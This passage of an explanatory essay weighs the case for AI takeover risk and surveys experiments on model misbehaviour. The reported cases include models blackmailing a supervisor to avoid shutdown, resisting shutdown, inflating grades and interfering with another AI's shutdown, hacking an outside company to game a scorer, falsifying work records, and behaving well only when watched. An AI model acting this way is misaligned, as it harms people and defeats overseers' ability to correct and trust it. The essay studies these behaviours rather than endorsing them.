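- AI understands the world in ways that people can't grasp, so it couldn't usefully ask them what they want, any more than someone could ask a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Better computer security might be enough at the first level but would do little at the third. Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could argue convincingly that RSI would stop at a particular level.

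### Multiplying the steps

Reason calls the case for extinction "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Its objection is that even if each of the scenario's five claims looks plausible, they may be unlikely to all be true.

The usual reply is that the steps aren't independent, because one fact about the world could make all of them more likely. Suppose there is an even chance that present methods lead to AI far more capable than people. If they do, each of the five claims has a probability of 0.95, and if they don't, each has a probability of 0.3. The average for each claim is 0.625. Multiplying five of these gives

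$$0.625^5 \approx 0.10,$$

but the true probability that all five hold is

$$\frac{0.95^5 + 0.3^5}{2} \approx 0.39.$$

Somebody who treated the claims as separate would underestimate the danger by a factor of four.

Links between the claims can also lower the total probability. A misaligned AI that couldn't control its successor might slow the loop down, as Salib expects, so the third claim would make the second less likely. An early failed attack could frighten governments into restrictions that prevent a later attack from succeeding.

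The overall risk also depends on how the different routes to catastrophe are related. If a takeover, gradual disempowerment and a seizure of power each had a 10% chance, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. If they depended on the same circumstances, and so occurred together or not at all, it would be 10%. Both figures are for people losing power. The chance of extinction would be lower, because people could survive some of these outcomes.

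All these inputs are invented, and nobody has the data to replace them. To justify a very low probability of takeover, a sceptic has to argue that at least one of the five claims would probably fail even if the other four were true. The claim about self-sufficient AI is a promising one to challenge, because the necessary robots may take decades to develop. But that would mostly postpone the danger, and a very capable AI might use the time to gain control of the people it still needed.

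### Slowing the loop

The main proposals from the autumn of 2026 would let outsiders see how far the loop has gone and keep it slow enough for people to follow. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving and what goes wrong, because existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of their paper, also lists auditors based inside the companies, a speed limit on capabilities, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and international agreements to pace progress, with ways to check compliance. Field and colleagues found that almost all their researchers favoured transparency but were divided over "red lines" that would trigger a major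 response, partly because a threshold precise enough to enforce may miss the real danger. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except its favourite. Requiring human approval for each step may achieve little if people simply accept what the AI recommends. Conitzer fears they would, since even experienced judges tend to defer to much simpler software that labels a defendant "high-risk". People at the October event disagreed about whether the choice to start RSI is a prisoner's dilemma. Conitzer's working group filled a spreadsheet with conditions for going ahead, and in November he wrote that he would first want a coherent way to think about the question.

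## Do today's systems reason about people in this way?

AI systems have threatened people, ignored shutdown requests and broken into a company's computers. But an AI can harm people without considering whether it needs them. For example, an AI told to free up disk space may delete the user's wedding photos without having any view about the user.

To support the claim that an AI would see people as more of a burden or threat than a help, researchers would want to find three signs in the same AI across many situations. It would pursue a goal of its own, whatever task people gave it. It would try to survive, or to ensure that a successor with the same goal took over. It would treat people well while they were useful and worse once they were useless or in its way. Experiments so far have mostly looked for one of these signs at a time.

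### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for stable goals in 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they swapped the options in case the order affected the answer.

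They then gave each outcome an average utility, $\mu$, and a variance, $\sigma^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. To predict a choice between outcomes 1 and 2, they divided the gap between the averages by the combined spread:

$$z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}.$$

The probability that the model prefers outcome 1 is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, then $z = 1$ and the model should choose the outcome with the higher average about 84% of the time. This method fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples showed circular preferences like those of Omohundro's traveller, who keeps paying for the next journey.

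To compare lives and wellbeing, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's utility for $N$ units of something:

$$U(N) = a \ln N + b.$$

If $a$ is the same for American and Japanese lives, the model treats $e^{(b_J-b_A)/a}$ American lives as equal to one Japanese life. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, this number was about ten. GPT-4o also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

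Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing an AI that ranks itself above people. But larger models had stronger preferences against outcomes that would give an AI power through force. They were less willing to have their strongest preferences reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't mean the models actively resist such changes.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a ranking that wouldn't otherwise exist. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) used two scales to test GPT-4o's preferences between the lives of people from the same countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured people from some countries. On a five-point scale, it chose "no preference" for every pair. Someone who has to choose between two identical chairs might always take the one on the left, even though he wouldn't give up ten chairs to get it.

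This test covered nationalities, not GPT-4o's view of its own wellbeing, and a neutral answer could mask a real bias. Still, the problem goes beyond one model. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. These neutral answers made up between 48% and 100% of stated preferences, depending on the model.

### From preferences to behaviour

A stable ranking matters much less if it doesn't affect what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, worked out how seven models ranked outcomes such as policies and the number of lives saved in different countries. The rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won.

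Zhou and Ackerman had each model write two versions, one for an outcome it ranked high and one for an outcome it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the versions without knowing which was which. Similar comparisons tested other changes to the instructions.

| First version | Second version | How often the first won |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome the model ranks low | 51.2% |
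| Appeals to the model to do well | Makes no appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds something harmful | Names no outcome | 40.5% |

The 51.2% is statistically indistinguishable from chance. The models could write better when asked, so they had room to improve but apparently didn't try harder for outcomes they ranked high. They did write worse when winning would fund something harmful, so outcomes can affect their work. Developers probably trained them to avoid those harms, but nobody trained them to prefer one nationality to another. None of the outcomes concerned the models' own survival, which might motivate them more.

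Some of the preferences AI models have do affect their behaviour. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), twenty models from ten providers had to carry out the tasks they chose. They picked the shorter version more often when a task was tedious, such as sorting, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. But a model can have preferences like these without having any plans for the people who assign the tasks.

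### Blackmail in a simulated company

In 2025 Anthropic published a study of what it called *agentic misalignment*, in which models worked inside fictional companies. In the best-known case, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Claude read emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at five o'clock and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs, and models from many other developers also sometimes did serious harm.

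Here a model does seem to treat a person as an obstacle and his secret as a way to remove it. It may have been protecting a goal the company had given it. Anthropic tested this explanation by giving models no explicit goal and telling them that the replacement would have exactly the same priorities. Most of them still blackmailed him, according to a passage quoted in a comment on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's *Self-preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025).

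According to the classic theory of instrumental goals, an AI that cared only about those priorities should have welcomed a more capable successor that shared them. Some models doubted that the successor had the same priorities. Others said that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspected a mixture of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion about the test, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

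Later models behave much better on this test. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran two of the scenarios with models from several companies. All the models refused to pass confidential files to a competitor. In the blackmail scenario, they either refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal.

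Anthropic's account of how it achieved this helps readers judge how significant a result of zero is. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the ethical reasoning behind it, misconduct fell to 3%. Anthropic then got the same improvement from a much smaller set of examples in which a *user* had an ethical problem and the AI gave advice.

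The advice examples are the most encouraging result because they look so different from the test that a model that learned from them must have learned something fairly general. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A low score can therefore mean that a model has better values, or only that it has learned how to behave in scenarios like the test's.

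### Shutting models down

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a simpler experiment, which Thorstad also describes in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems until they received a warning that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time and went on to answer more problems.

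An instruction to allow shutdown cut resistance to shutdown to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Even when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. Thorstad cautions against generalising from one task in which nobody was at risk of harm, particularly since most of the resistance came from one model.

The models may just have been trying to finish the maths. Rajamanoharan and Nanda at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version of the instructions.

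| What Gemini knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| It must solve the problems | 7% |
| It must also allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace it after a wipe | 100% |
| The shutdown comes after it has finished | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, and Gemini often tried to save or submit its answers first, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. The fourth row is the most informative, because the threat of a wipe should have made Gemini less compliant if it had strongly valued its own survival. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that it might have a weak preference for survival that clear instructions override.

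A commenter replied that this is what instrumental convergence predicts. An AI doesn't need a permanent wish to survive if it works out, each time someone gives it a task, that it can't finish the task while switched off. On this view, clearer instructions fix one symptom, and longer training on difficult tasks will make the underlying reasoning stronger. One of the defenders answered that an AI that gets its goals from instructions can get its limits from them too. He was more worried about an AI with an unlimited, long-term goal that nobody had given it.

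Both can be right about different dangers. An AI focused only on finishing its task could hurt a user who forgets to mention an important limit. But the maths experiments provide little evidence that the models had goals of their own.

### Protecting other models

Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested whether eight models would protect another AI, and found what they regard as a goal that nobody had assigned. In one scenario, a model had to grade another AI's work, and the company's rules called for a grade low enough to trigger that AI's shutdown. In others, the model managed the files that contained the other AI. Records of past work described the other AI as cooperative, middling or uncooperative.

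All eight models sometimes protected the other AI by disobeying instructions, in some cases up to 99% of the time. They inflated its marks, interfered with its shutdown or kept a copy of it. They did this more often for a cooperative partner, but sometimes even for an uncooperative one. Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions hadn't mentioned protecting the other AI (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026).

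*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication on five of the models, tested whether models protect other AIs more than they protect people. It replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose his job after a low score. The four models tested this way protected him about as much as they protected an AI, whereas we would expect them to favour the AI if AIs were forming a group with interests opposed to ours. The replication also confirmed that models favour cooperative partners, though it often found different rates.

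So the behaviour looks more like excessive leniency towards a colleague than loyalty to other AIs. *I'm sorry HAL, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that models may have absorbed loyalty from human writing, or may apply their training against causing harm too broadly. Either explanation could also account for why they protected the employee.

Companies that use AI to check AI still have reason to worry, because a lenient examiner can let a dangerous model through without a self-interested motive. It may also know that it is breaking the rules. In 99% of cases where Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, misbehaved, its written reasoning identified the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead.

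### The attack on Hugging Face

Researchers invented the supervisor and the employee, but the July attack mentioned earlier was on a real company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the attack. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files before and during it, and about 700 of the 1,200 agents took part.

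The trouble usually began when agents were given cybersecurity tasks that were accidentally impossible. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and they believed the automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to fool.

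Agents recognised that the attack went beyond their tasks and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which doesn't look like simple selfishness. They also researched ways to falsify the records of their work, and succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, according to the LessWrong version of METR's report.

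The agents harmed an outside company as a by-product of trying to pass a test. In this respect they resembled, on a vastly smaller scale, the AI that turns the solar system into computers to solve a maths problem. METR's main conclusions include nothing about the agents deciding that people were dispensable.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to search more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says it disclosed any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions that METR wants future investigations to answer, including whether agents would have gone further in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had encouraged the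 behaviour. If training rewarded agents for getting a high score by any means, the same approach could appear in tasks unrelated to computer security.

### Tests, stories and successors

A model may detect that a situation isn't real. Among the runs in which Gemini didn't comply immediately, it raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of those without an advance warning and 89% of those with one. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room in which a voice tells you that taking the key will end the game, and you may assume that getting around the voice is part of the game.

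Recognising a test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, or make it look safer if it realises that someone is checking for misconduct. Potter and colleagues found that some models behaved better when they thought people were watching. The blackmail test also became famous, so later models may have learned about it. *Narration-of-Thought* calls for harder, less public scenarios.

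Models are also trained on many stories about AIs that turn on people. Anthropic now thinks the blackmail came mostly from what models learned in pretraining, which its later training failed to correct. *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* reports that the company partly blames science fiction. In one of Anthropic's experiments, training on documents about Claude's principles and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

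That weakens the blackmail result as evidence of a lasting desire to survive, since a model may just be continuing a familiar kind of story. The behaviour can still do harm, because a model that plays the villain with access to a real email account can threaten a real person.

Predicting how a much more capable successor would behave is even harder, partly because the trends across today's models conflict. In *Utility Engineering*, larger models were more averse to force but less willing to have their values changed. The three most capable models in Schlatter's experiment resisted shutdown, whereas larger models in the Qwen 3.5 family generally protected other AIs less than smaller ones did.

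Training can also change the form of a problem without reducing it. The replication of Potter's work followed a small open model, OLMo, through three stages of training. The model's total rate of misconduct hardly changed, but it less often copied other AIs to safety and more often behaved well only when observed. A developer who counted only the copying would have thought the training was working.

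Under the cooperate-or-act inequality, a misaligned AI with little chance of winning would also behave well today. Anthropic acknowledges that its checks can't yet rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action by itself. None of the models in these experiments could have kept running for long without people, so nobody has yet seen how an AI behaves when it could.
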